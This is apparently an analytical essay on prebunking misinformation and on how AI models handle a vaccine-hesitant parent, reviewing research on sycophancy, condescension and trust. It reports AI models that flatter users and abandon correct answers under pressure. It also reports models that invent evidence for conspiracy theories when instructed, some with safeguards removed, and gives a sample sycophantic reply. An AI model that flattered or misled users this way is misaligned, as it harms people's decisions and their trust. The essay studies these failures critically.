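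*Signal detection theory* separates the two changes. It assumes that each claim seems more or less dubious to a person, who calls it false if it seems dubious enough. False claims seem more dubious on average, but some true claims seem more dubious than some false ones. The person's *discrimination* is how far apart the two kinds of claim are on average, and their *response bias* is their general tendency to call claims true or false. In the example, dubiousness follows a bell curve for each kind of claim, and the averages start one standard deviation apart. More suspicion lowers the threshold for calling a claim false by half a standard deviation, while better judgement moves the averages half a standard deviation further apart.

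Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used this method to reanalyse 13 experimental and control groups from five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. The ability to tell true news from false improved by d = 0.17 among people who played the games and by 0.09 in the control groups, who played Tetris or nothing, a difference that could easily be chance. The tendency to call news false rose by 0.57 among players and by 0.16 in the control groups, a reliable difference. Four other teams later repeated a *Bad News* experiment with more true posts, and the game reduced belief in true posts about as much as in false ones.

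Researchers often test for better judgement by checking whether the gap between average ratings of true and false items has widened. Higham has shown that this can mislead. A trusting parent might reject 31 of the 100 false claims and 7 of the true ones. The same increase in suspicion as before would raise these figures to 50 and 16, so the gap would grow from 24 to 34 even though the parent would be no better at telling true claims from false ones. The gap grows because the first claims a trusting person starts to reject are the ones that already seemed most dubious, and most of those are false.

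Supporters of inoculation have responded with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, considers this strong evidence but notes that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If the invented posts in these experiments had clearer signs of manipulation than real misinformation does, people could learn to spot those signs and gain little outside the experiment. Another pooled analysis, of 30 experiments, found no improvement in discrimination. Earlier work found that fact-checks and media-literacy tips also made people more doubtful of true claims, so it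 is too early to dismiss the worry that technique training does the same.

The design of the training may matter. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that adding feedback exercises to inoculation games improved players' ability to tell true information from false. Feedback can presumably show players when they have been too suspicious as well as too trusting.

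Prebunks of specific claims are less open to the criticism that they create general suspicion, because they can include true information. In the trials by Carey and colleagues that tested factual knowledge, prebunks made people more likely to accept true statements about elections and reject false ones. General suspicion would have reduced belief in both. This supports Costello's expectation that people benefit more from answers to particular claims than from general lessons about misleading techniques.

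### Prebunking people who are already suspicious

Extra suspicion does more harm to people who have too much of it already. Compare the trusting parent with a suspicious one who has the same ability to tell true from false, but who calls 84 of the false claims false and also 50 of the true ones. If both become more suspicious by the same amount as before, they respond very differently:

- The trusting parent rejects 19 more false claims and 9 more true ones.
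- The suspicious parent rejects 9 more false claims and 19 more true ones.

Training that seems helpful in a sample of ordinary volunteers could therefore leave people who distrust health agencies worse informed.

The warning in a prebunk is a particular problem for people who think that officials lie. They may agree that powerful groups want to mislead the public and conclude that the prebunk is an example. In the third trial by Carey and colleagues, the facts reduced Republicans' belief in false claims less when they came with the warning. Belief still fell, from 41% in the control group to 24% with the warning and 20% without it. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, said in the Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people who get such a warning "can become more skeptical of the message itself".

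The best evidence comparing people with different levels of trust is more encouraging. In Brazil, Carey and colleagues compared the third of participants who had the least confidence in the 2022 election beforehand with the third who had the most. On four of six measures of election confidence and beliefs about fraud, the prebunk had a reliably larger effect on the least confident. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because about 35% of all participants had already given that election the highest possible confidence rating. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrustful people ignore official information. The Brazilian prebunk used material from the country's electoral court, which runs the elections these participants doubted. The American prebunks named the Department of Homeland Security as their source.

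These people distrusted elections, but not necessarily institutions in general. Roozenbeek and colleagues measured populist views and a tendency to believe in conspiracies, which both overlap with general distrust of institutions, and neither consistently changed how well their videos worked. Linegar and colleagues found that their AI-written articles reduced belief in the rumours among Republicans, Democrats and independents, with no significant difference between the groups and no sign of backfire.

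### When an assistant could prebunk

People usually ask an assistant about a claim because they have already heard it, so most conversations begin too late for prebunking in the strict sense. Linegar and colleagues suggest delivering prebunks through chatbots, but their participants read an article the researchers assigned. An assistant has to fit the warning into a conversation the user started for some other reason.

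After debunking one story, an assistant can prebunk others like it. Once the parent has discussed the nephew who stopped talking, the assistant can add that they will probably hear similar stories, and that the same explanation applies to those.

Some rumours are predictable because they follow predictable events. Election results often change as officials count postal ballots, and losing candidates may call this fraud. *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust* (Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues, 2024) found that a message about delayed results could protect trust in them. When someone asks how to vote by post, an assistant could also explain why the count may take days. Similarly, when parents ask what to expect after a measles vaccination, it could mention that a fever or a mild rash sometimes follows about a week later. The parents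 would then be less likely to take either as a sign that something had gone wrong.

It is harder to decide whether to mention autism to a parent who has asked only about the appointment. Mentioning it might introduce the claim to a parent who has never heard it, or make a suspicious parent wonder why the assistant brought it up. The assistant could instead explain how researchers monitor vaccine safety, without warning about people who spread misinformation. The results from Carey and colleagues suggest that such a warning would add little.

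Assistants that remember earlier conversations could also provide boosters. If the parent returns the week before the appointment, the assistant could briefly ask what they recall about the timing of autism symptoms and fill in what they have forgotten. Maertens and colleagues think quizzing people helped preserve the effect of their videos. Their results also suggest that the reminder should repeat the explanation rather than the warning.

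## Can an assistant disagree without flattering or talking down?

The parent may not want a reminder of why the nephew's symptoms prove little. An assistant can avoid friction by agreeing, or it can correct the parent with a lecture. Researchers have measured sycophancy in many ways, but there is much less direct evidence about condescension.

### How training rewards agreement

Companies first train a model to predict text and then adjust it to produce replies that people like. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people choose the better of two replies, many times over. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the model so its replies score well with that program. This reinforces whatever made people prefer a reply, which may include agreement as well as accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*,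 cite evidence that people can favour replies that agree with the user even when those replies are no more truthful.

Flattery should be worst where people cannot check the answer. Suppose 100 people each choose between a reply that corrects a user's mistake and one that agrees with it. Everyone who knows the answer chooses the correction, and 70% of those who don't know choose the agreeable reply. If the question is about the capital of France, perhaps 90 people know the answer, and the correction wins by 93 to 7. If it is about what vaccine studies found, perhaps only 20 know, and the agreeable reply wins by 56 to 44. Training on these choices would teach the model to correct mistakes about capitals but agree with mistakes about vaccines.

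In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

An assistant can be sycophantic without saying anything false. Cheng (2025) uses the term *social sycophancy* for telling people what they implicitly want to hear. A user who writes "I think I did something wrong" may hope to hear that they didn't, so a model can flatter them by disagreeing. An assistant could also decline to endorse the autism claim but praise the parent for following their instincts, which the parent might reasonably take as support for refusing the vaccine.

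Cheng's team later tested 11 leading models on personal conflicts. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In experiments with 2,405 people, one sycophantic conversation made participants less willing to apologise or repair a relationship, but they preferred the sycophantic models.

### Training a model to be warm

Training an assistant to be friendlier can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to keep the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then asked each model and its original version questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got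 between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models made more mistakes, especially when the user's message also contained a false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Additional errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness in particular | 11.9 |
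| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows are closest to the parent's situation. Adding emotion to a false belief made only about one point of difference, so most of the extra error came from the false belief. The researchers tested happiness, sadness and anger, but the parent is probably afraid. Telling the models how much was at stake hardly changed the gap between the warm and original versions.

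Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to show that warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test. When the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Simply instructing a model to be warm also tended to increase errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported the same main averages but tested the cold style on only two models.

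The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too, and the five models are now old. More importantly, the experiment does not show that a warm assistant must be less accurate, because the researchers trained for style alone. A developer could also train a model on examples of someone kindly telling a worried user that they are wrong, as good doctors do.

### Holding a position under pressure

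A parent who hears that the vaccine is safe may well object, so an assistant also has to keep to a correct answer when challenged. Jordan Rodriguez of the University of Arizona and colleagues tested seven models with 100 false statements, from "Cheese is green" to obscure claims, repeating each 50 times in a single conversation. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that the models endorsed the false statement in anywhere from 0.08% of replies (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 12.3% (ChatGPT 3.5). ChatGPT 3.5 endorsed 3 of the 100 statements at first and 18 by the fiftieth repetition, sometimes switching back and forth. Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the endorsements.

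Five of the seven models endorsed falsehoods in less than 1.5% of replies. This is reassuring, particularly because developers have since replaced all seven. But the test repeated one sentence 50 times, which few people do, and most people who disagree give a reason. The researchers also used 33 increasingly forceful prompts that ended in insults. DeepSeek-R1 gave in most often, though the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* attributes this mostly to sarcastic answers that the researchers could not reliably interpret.

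Newer models have done worse when the user argues. In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London published a test in which researchers challenged models' correct answers about the climate by simply disagreeing, claiming to be experts, or arguing from invented evidence. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports that users can quickly persuade popular models to abandon established facts. All 15 models tested gave up a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection, according to Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*. Illingworth tried the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and only ChatGPT gave way, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. That test was very small, but it suggests that the 15 models may not represent the assistant a particular parent uses. Even when the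 user doesn't argue, the framing of a prompt systematically changes how models correct misinformation, as Krastev, Sweatman and colleagues (2025) found in *Epistemic Fragility in Large Language Models*.

An assistant should change its answer when the user offers a good reason. The parent might point out that a study was too small or that the assistant misreported it, and refusing to concede would then be another way of not listening. Sycophancy is changing the answer because the user is displeased or claims a status irrelevant to what the studies found.

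### The gap between accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain tested whether people like an assistant that holds its position. They set up four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful, one to be gently agreeable, and one to agree even if that meant contradicting the facts, and they gave the fourth no special instructions. All four did about equally well on neutral general-knowledge questions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, 82% of the accuracy-first version's final answers were correct, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions, 45% for the gently agreeable one and 9% for the most agreeable.

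The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, each with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 3.7 for trust and 3.8 for satisfaction, compared with 4.3 and 4.4 for the ordinary version. People also found the accuracy-first version the least respectful of the four, despite its instructions. Making the ordinary version more agreeable did not improve its ratings, perhaps because it was already very agreeable. In another test, the ordinary version accepted the assumptions in users' messages about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for the accuracy-first version. For example, if a parent asks how long to delay the vaccine to lower the risk of autism, an assistant that answers with a number of months implicitly accepts the false belief that the vaccine can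 cause autism.

The factual tests were separate, so the participants could not tell which version was more accurate and did not knowingly choose a less reliable assistant. The experiment also does not show what they disliked, because the instructions changed both how often the model disagreed and how it expressed disagreement, and the participants might have been right about the opinions they discussed. But a company that judged these four versions by user ratings would have had no reason to choose the accurate one.

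For people who distrust institutions, perceived bias may be a bigger problem than perceived rudeness. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, suspicion that ChatGPT favoured the other side made its arguments less persuasive. If disagreement itself creates this suspicion, an assistant that honestly disagrees may become less persuasive. Costello and colleagues found that an AI arguing *for* a conspiracy theory gained more trust than one arguing against it, which suggests that people reward agreement even when it is plainly harmful.

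### How agreeable answers mislead a careful user

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a sycophantic assistant can mislead someone who reasons perfectly from what they see, even if they are not vain and have no desire to be right.

They model a user who chooses between several hypotheses using Bayes' rule, so each piece of evidence *d* supports a hypothesis *h* in proportion to *p*(*d* | *h*), the chance of seeing that evidence if *h* is true. If the evidence is a fair sample from the world, repeated updating leads the user towards the hypothesis that fits the world best. But if the user tells the assistant their current guess, *h\**, and the assistant supplies examples that fit it, the evidence comes from *p*(*d* | *h\**). The same updating then makes the user increasingly sure of *h\**, whether or not it is true.

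Batista and Griffiths also prove that a population of such users makes no progress. If 70 of 100 people favour the first of two hypotheses and 30 favour the second, an agreeable assistant leaves the expected split at 70 to 30. The examples people receive match, on average, what their existing beliefs predicted, so they carry no information about the world. But the individuals become more certain.

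Suppose the parent, who is 80% sure that the vaccine causes autism, asks an assistant for ten accounts of how children's autism first became noticeable. The parent thinks that about 60% of such accounts would begin soon after an injection if the vaccine caused autism, and about 30% if it did not. In a fair sample, three of the ten might begin that way, and the parent's estimate would fall to 39%. If the assistant instead picks ten accounts that all begin soon after an injection, and the parent takes them for a fair sample, the estimate rises above 99.9%. A fact-checker who examined the accounts one at a time might find nothing wrong, because all ten could be true.

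To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule behind sets of three numbers. Everyone began with 2-4-6, guessed a rule, saw another set from an AI model, and guessed again. The rule was that all the numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increasing by two". A set like 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it can't reveal the mistake, but 2-8-14 can because its numbers are even and don't increase by two.

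| How the AI chose the next numbers | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| As it liked, with instructions to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, with no special instructions (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary model did about as badly as those whose AI was instructed to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. Praise did not make the results worse, which suggests that the selection of examples did the harm. The difference between confirming and contradicting people's guesses could be due to chance, so that comparison does not support the theory. A number puzzle is also very different from a decision about a child. But the puzzle had no connection with anyone's identity or politics, so motivated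 reasoning probably doesn't explain the result.

The analysis suggests that, whatever its tone, an assistant should choose its examples without regard to what the user believes, or else tell the user how it chose them. A parent who knew that the assistant had searched only for stories that matched the parent's beliefs would learn nothing from those stories, and so would not be misled.

### Trust bought with false balance

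A chatbot can also please people who distrust the mainstream by giving their view equal standing. The communication researcher Shreya Dubey and colleagues built a news chatbot called Infobot that offered eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science, and four argued against climate action or called climate change a hoax. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies in which people read summaries of the articles and then rated the chatbot.

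The first study compared 84 Americans who strongly believed in conspiracy theories with 93 who did not. The believers trusted Infobot more, liked it more and were more eager to use such a chatbot again. But the two groups held similar views on whether humans cause global warming. The second study therefore selected 58 people by their beliefs about climate change, and again the 23 conspiracy believers trusted the chatbot more.

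Dubey and colleagues suspect that believers saw the chatbot, Infobot, as fair because it put their views on an equal footing with mainstream science. This is plausible, but everyone used the same balanced chatbot, so the studies can't show that balance caused the trust. Believers might have trusted any chatbot more than a newspaper. Trusting Infobot also didn't mean listening to both sides equally. In the first study, believers opened about as many mainstream articles as other people did, but spent less time reading them than the alternative ones.

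If Dubey is right about the cause, the believers trusted Infobot because it misrepresented the state of the evidence, which makes their trust unwarranted in the sense that Jacovi and colleagues define. A more accurate version that gave the hoax theory only the space it deserves would presumably have lost their trust. Dubey recognises the danger, and told Dolan that a balanced presentation of climate change is "not a neutral act in itself".

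An assistant that offered the parent four articles blaming the vaccine for autism and four clearing it would have the same fault. But it could fairly present several sides on whether schools should require vaccination, because the answer depends on how people weigh parents' freedom against other children's safety. Goldenberg complained that officials treat questions like this, which depend on values, as if science had settled them. An assistant that separates these questions from factual ones can be even-handed about policy without implying that the evidence on autism is evenly divided.

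### Politeness, moralising and contempt

*Psychological reactance* is the urge to resist when someone seems to threaten one's freedom to decide. Even a factually correct lecture on responsible parenthood could provoke it. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, vaccine sceptics felt that an AI threatened this freedom more than a supposed human did, and the AI changed their minds less. Velez and Liu found that emotional attacks made people's positions more extreme. But neither experiment varied condescension, which is usually polite on the surface.

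Rabb and colleagues' experiment on antisemitic theories comes closest to testing moralising. One group read a message calling such theories dangerous but received no evidence. The message did not backfire, but it lowered belief by only about 3.8 points, less than a third of the debunking dialogue's effect, and some of that drop may have been politeness towards the researchers.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues had an AI model rate the first message of each debunking dialogue on 16 persuasive strategies, which they combined into five groups. They then estimated how much further belief fell when a message scored one standard deviation higher on one group, with the other four held constant.

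| Strategy | Further fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Facts and reasoned rebuttal | 4.9 |
| Citing sources and experts | 3.2 |
| Rapport and common ground | −0.1 |
| Appeals to harm and empathy | −0.8 |
| Stories and metaphors | −1.1 |

The last three estimates are indistinguishable from zero, although a more flexible analysis found that appeals to harm and empathy were associated with slightly smaller changes in belief. The researchers did not assign these strategies at random, so the model may have adapted its approach to people who were already easier or harder to persuade. But the randomised comparisons also suggest that rapport made little difference. When the model was told only to inform, it dropped most of its efforts to build rapport and persuaded people just as well. The human-like tone that Boissin and colleagues tested also had no detectable effect.

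Skipping compliments therefore does an assistant little harm. Manner may still matter, because even the least friendly of these versions was businesslike. An assistant may need little warmth as long as it shows no contempt. The positive result for citing experts is also surprising, since suspicious people might be expected to resent them. However, the participants were conspiracy believers, and the analysis did not look separately at those who distrust institutions.

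Participants who had not changed their minds explained why in their own words. The researchers checked these explanations for complaints that the AI lacked depth, evidence or objectivity, repeated itself, drifted off the subject or was obsequious. So flattery can irritate the people it is meant to please. At least one criticism appeared in 22% of the explanations from people whose belief fell by up to 20 points, but in only 6% when belief fell further. Something about the AI may have annoyed people and made it less persuasive, or they may have found fault with it because it had not convinced them.

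### Asking questions instead of arguing

An assistant might avoid both flattery and lecturing by only asking questions. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* with people who believed a conspiracy theory but had some doubts, rating it 6 to 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. *Street epistemology* means talking with people about how they came to a belief and how reliable their reasons are, without arguing against it. The chatbot first asked for a person's reasons and then discussed their reservations. Other participants wrote down either their reasons or their reservations without talking to an AI.

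Belief fell in all three groups, and the chatbot did no better than the writing tasks. Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, because the researchers selected people with high initial ratings. The most conspiracy-minded participants did not change their minds, and Meyer and colleagues think reflection might even strengthen their beliefs. The parent at their most suspicious is probably more like these people than like the average participant.

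Reflection also weakened ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that spicy food is good for the metabolism, about as much as it weakened conspiracy beliefs. This is a serious drawback, because questions that make people less sure of whatever they believe could weaken a parent's confidence in a sound vaccine as easily as their fear of it. Accurate evidence doesn't have this drawback, because it favours one answer over another.

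Meyer and colleagues argue that asking questions respects people's autonomy and avoids manipulation. But if the parent asked directly whether the vaccine causes autism, and the assistant replied by asking how they had come to think so, many people would find that more patronising than a plain "no". Questions are more useful for finding out what the parent is worried about, so that the assistant can address it.

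### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI announced a major revision in February 2025 in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The revised rules, which thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, include "Don't be sycophantic", "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view". The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reports that, in the revision, OpenAI also expected models to search for the truth together with users and to take clear positions on disinformation. OpenAI has revised the document again since then.

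The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 likewise rules out flattery. It also criticises moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance and being condescending about people's ability to handle information and make their own decisions. On contested political questions, Claude is supposed to be even-handed and generally keep its opinions to itself, but avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. The two companies therefore want the parent to get much the same response, a direct answer about autism without moralising.

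A written rule does not guarantee that an assistant will follow it. OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o about two months after publishing a rule against sycophancy. The rules also leave developers to decide which questions are contested, and the CDC's new page makes that harder. An assistant that treated a question as open whenever a major health agency said so would now have to present the claim that vaccines cause autism as unsettled. To avoid that, it has to judge the studies directly, which is also what a parent who distrusts the agency would want.

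### Three replies to the parent

Suppose the parent writes that their nephew stopped talking two weeks after his measles vaccination, that even the CDC now admits it can't rule out a link, and that health agencies have lied before. The parent then asks whether the vaccine will make their own child autistic. A sycophantic assistant might reply:

> You're right to trust your instincts, and you've clearly done your research. Many parents describe exactly what happened to your nephew. Even the CDC no longer says the evidence rules out a link, so your questions make sense. Some parents feel more comfortable waiting until their child is older. You know your child best.

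The assistant never says that vaccines cause autism, and its sentences about other parents and the CDC are true. The reply still misleads because the assistant mentions only what fits the parent's theory, as in Batista and Griffiths' analysis of selection. It praises research it has not seen. It also presents delaying vaccination as a matter of comfort, although waiting would leave the child unprotected against measles and would not make autism less likely.

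A condescending assistant might reply:

> I understand that vaccines can feel scary, especially with so much misinformation online. But it's important to rely on credible sources instead of anecdotes. The science is settled: vaccines do not cause autism. Choosing not to vaccinate puts vulnerable children at risk. Please speak to a healthcare professional about your concerns.

This reply gets the facts right and would probably pass an accuracy test. But the parent mentioned a nephew, not something they had read online, and the assistant dismisses him as an anecdote without explaining why the timing proves little. "Credible sources" presumably means the agencies the parent has just said they distrust. The parent would expect to hear "the science is settled" whether or not it was true, so it gives them no reason to change their mind. When the assistant brings up vulnerable children, it reproaches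 the parent about other people's children instead of answering the question about their own.

A sound reply might read:

> No, the measles vaccine won't make your child autistic. I can't tell you why your nephew stopped talking, but signs of autism often appear in the second year of life, soon after the age when most children get this vaccine, so some children will lose words shortly after an injection even if it has nothing to do with it. You have good reason not to take health agencies on trust. In 1955 US officials cleared polio vaccine that turned out to contain live virus, and it paralysed children. The CDC's new page is right that studies haven't ruled out every possible link, but no study could do that for anything, and the page doesn't show that vaccines cause autism. Danish researchers followed 657,461 children and found that those who had the vaccine were no more likely to develop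 autism than those who hadn't, even among children with an autistic brother or sister. You can check this without relying on the CDC or me by searching for "Hviid 2019 measles autism" and reading the summary. The researchers worked for a Danish government institute, and part of the money came from a foundation that controls a drug company, though not one that makes this vaccine. The vaccine does have risks. Roughly one child in 3,000 to 4,000 has a seizure brought on by fever afterwards, which is frightening but rarely does lasting harm. If your child has ever had a seizure, a severe allergic reaction or a problem with their immune system, the doctor needs to know before the appointment.

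The assistant answers the question in its first word and then discusses the nephew, the parent's main reason for worrying. It doesn't claim to know what happened to him. The parent can assess the explanation about timing without trusting anyone.

The reply concedes a real failure involving a vaccine, which is more relevant than a general apology for past mistakes, but it does not treat that failure as evidence about autism. It also responds to the argument on the CDC's page. If the assistant ignored the page, it would seem to be hiding something, and if it called the page a lie, it would be asking the parent to choose between two authorities.

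The assistant offers one large study instead of forty, because a longer list would add little for someone who suspects it of choosing what to report. The parent can find the study's summary in a minute. The assistant says who paid for the study, since a suspicious reader would soon find out anyway and it is better to mention it first. It also discloses the risk of seizures, which is honest and prepares the parent for a worry that might otherwise replace the one about autism. It closes by asking about the parent's own child, a subject Goldenberg says officials neglect.

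These choices follow from the research, but nobody has tested the three replies against one another. Judging by Naveed and Fain's results, the parent might well rate the sycophantic reply highest.

The parent may also reply that they are a nurse and have seen this happen many times. The assistant can take that seriously by asking what they saw and explaining that a nurse who vaccinates hundreds of one-year-olds will meet several who later turn out to be autistic. It should stay just as definite about what the Danish study found, because the parent's job doesn't change the result.

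## Would the trust be warranted?

If the parent prefers the sycophantic reply, they may trust the assistant more because of it. That trust would be unwarranted, because it would persist even if the assistant became less accurate. To detect this problem, researchers have to compare an accurate assistant with a misleading one and see which one people trust more. Asking people how much they trust an assistant can't show whether their trust depends on its accuracy.

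### A test of whether trust follows accuracy

Suppose researchers randomly assign distrustful parents to discuss vaccines with an accurate assistant or with a misleading one that writes in the same style. They also ask a random half of each group to look up one of the studies the assistant described. All the parents then rate their trust in the assistant from 0 to 100.

| | Trust in the accurate assistant | Trust in the misleading assistant | Average trust | Difference |
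|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents who checked nothing | 78 | 76 | 77 | 2 |
| Parents who looked up a study | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 |

The parents who checked nothing would trust the assistant almost as much if it misled them, so hardly any of their trust is warranted. The parents who looked up a study trust assistants less on average, but much more of their trust is warranted. A company that judged its assistant by average trust would still be happiest with the first group. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), which concerns chatbots for community health workers, likewise recommends measuring directly whether trust matches reliability instead of inferring it from users' satisfaction.

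In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like this one. Psychology students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The students knew the AI might be wrong, but not that the researchers had told it which answer to argue for. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the AI was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question the student had answered correctly and confidently, and the AI argued for the wrong answer.

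| The AI's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the right answer after each conversation | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% accepted the AI's wrong answer | 38% accepted it |
| Always wrong | 21% accepted it | 48% accepted it |

These figures are for students who had conversations with the AI. Trust clearly followed accuracy only among those who learned the right answers. Among the rest, the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Students generally trusted the AI at first and lost that trust only when they saw evidence of its mistakes.

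Feedback only partly protected students from the AI's wrong answers. If the AI had a good record, they were more likely to give up a correct answer when it got one wrong. After four wrong answers in a row, the AI still persuaded 21% of students in conversation, compared with 6% when it only stated its answer. Its arguments seem to have partly made up for its bad record.

Even without feedback, students could sometimes resist a false answer. In the first conversations of two earlier experiments, which covered questions they felt sure about, the AI persuaded 84% of them when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. That gap disappeared on questions they felt unsure about, and the parent is unlikely to know enough about vaccine studies to notice a mistake. Students also had trouble telling why an AI was wrong. After seeing four wrong answers, they thought honest mistakes and instructions to mislead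 were about equally likely. The distinction matters to someone whose main complaint about health agencies is dishonesty.

Psychology students at one university don't represent distrustful people, but a much larger experiment with ordinary users found the same difficulty. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 Americans who use AI at least monthly each saw one chatbot answer about caring for a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong starting dose was five times the correct one. People trusted the chatbot only slightly more when its answer was correct (*d* = 0.08). If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone shown a correct answer would trust the chatbot more than someone shown a wrong one about 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. After the researchers revealed which answers were correct,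 *d* rose to 1.94 and the percentage to about 91%.

The parent will never get such clear feedback. Suppose 3 in 100 children receive an autism diagnosis whether or not they have the vaccine. If 100 parents follow an accurate assistant's advice and vaccinate, three will later see their child diagnosed, which will look like proof that the assistant was wrong. If 100 other parents follow a misleading assistant and refuse, 97 will see no autism and may credit the assistant, particularly if measles never reaches their town. A parent can therefore learn almost nothing from one child's outcome about which assistant to trust, and may draw the wrong conclusion.

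### When the AI argues for the false side

Distrustful users also have to consider that someone might deliberately set an assistant to mislead them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. They chose participants for being unsure about a theory, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100, and not for distrusting institutions. In three of the experiments, the models were allowed to invent evidence.

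The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference in size that could be due to chance. Of the people who heard arguments against the theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

Trust in AI rose more when the model was less accurate. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.52 after the model had argued for the theory and by 0.37 after it had argued against it. About 27% of the model's checkable claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 12% of those against. People also found the arguments for the theory stronger and more informative, and considered the AI about equally unbiased whichever side it took. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have liked hearing that a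 theory they half believed was true.

The gap in trust is small, at about 0.09 standard deviations, and the question was about AI technologies in general. The gap was similar but less certain with the ordinary GPT-4o. (One sentence in the article reports higher trust after arguments *against* the theories when all four experiments are combined, but this contradicts the abstract and discussion and is probably an error.) The size of the gap matters less than the finding that the AI did not lose trust by misleading people.

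The ordinary GPT-4o also misled people just as readily, and raised belief by 11.9 points. Costello and colleagues then told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points, but the model still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against a theory. The increase was smaller partly because, in 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it instead.

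The remaining 4.6 points suggest that fact-checking alone can't stop a model from misleading people. Only about 6% of the truthful model's claims in favour of the theories were false, so it persuaded people mostly by selecting true facts that supported the wrong conclusion. The sycophantic reply to the parent misleads in the same way.

The fourth experiment used four newer models with their standard safeguards and again gave them permission to invent evidence.

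| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did so | Its claims for the theory that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so a developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse. The other three results show that such resistance was not standard. They do not show how often these models mislead users who ask an ordinary question, because the researchers had instructed the models to mislead.

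Correction reversed the damage in the first experiment. Participants learned that the AI might have lied to them, then talked with a second AI that rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately and with an admission of deception, and someone misled by a real assistant would probably get neither.

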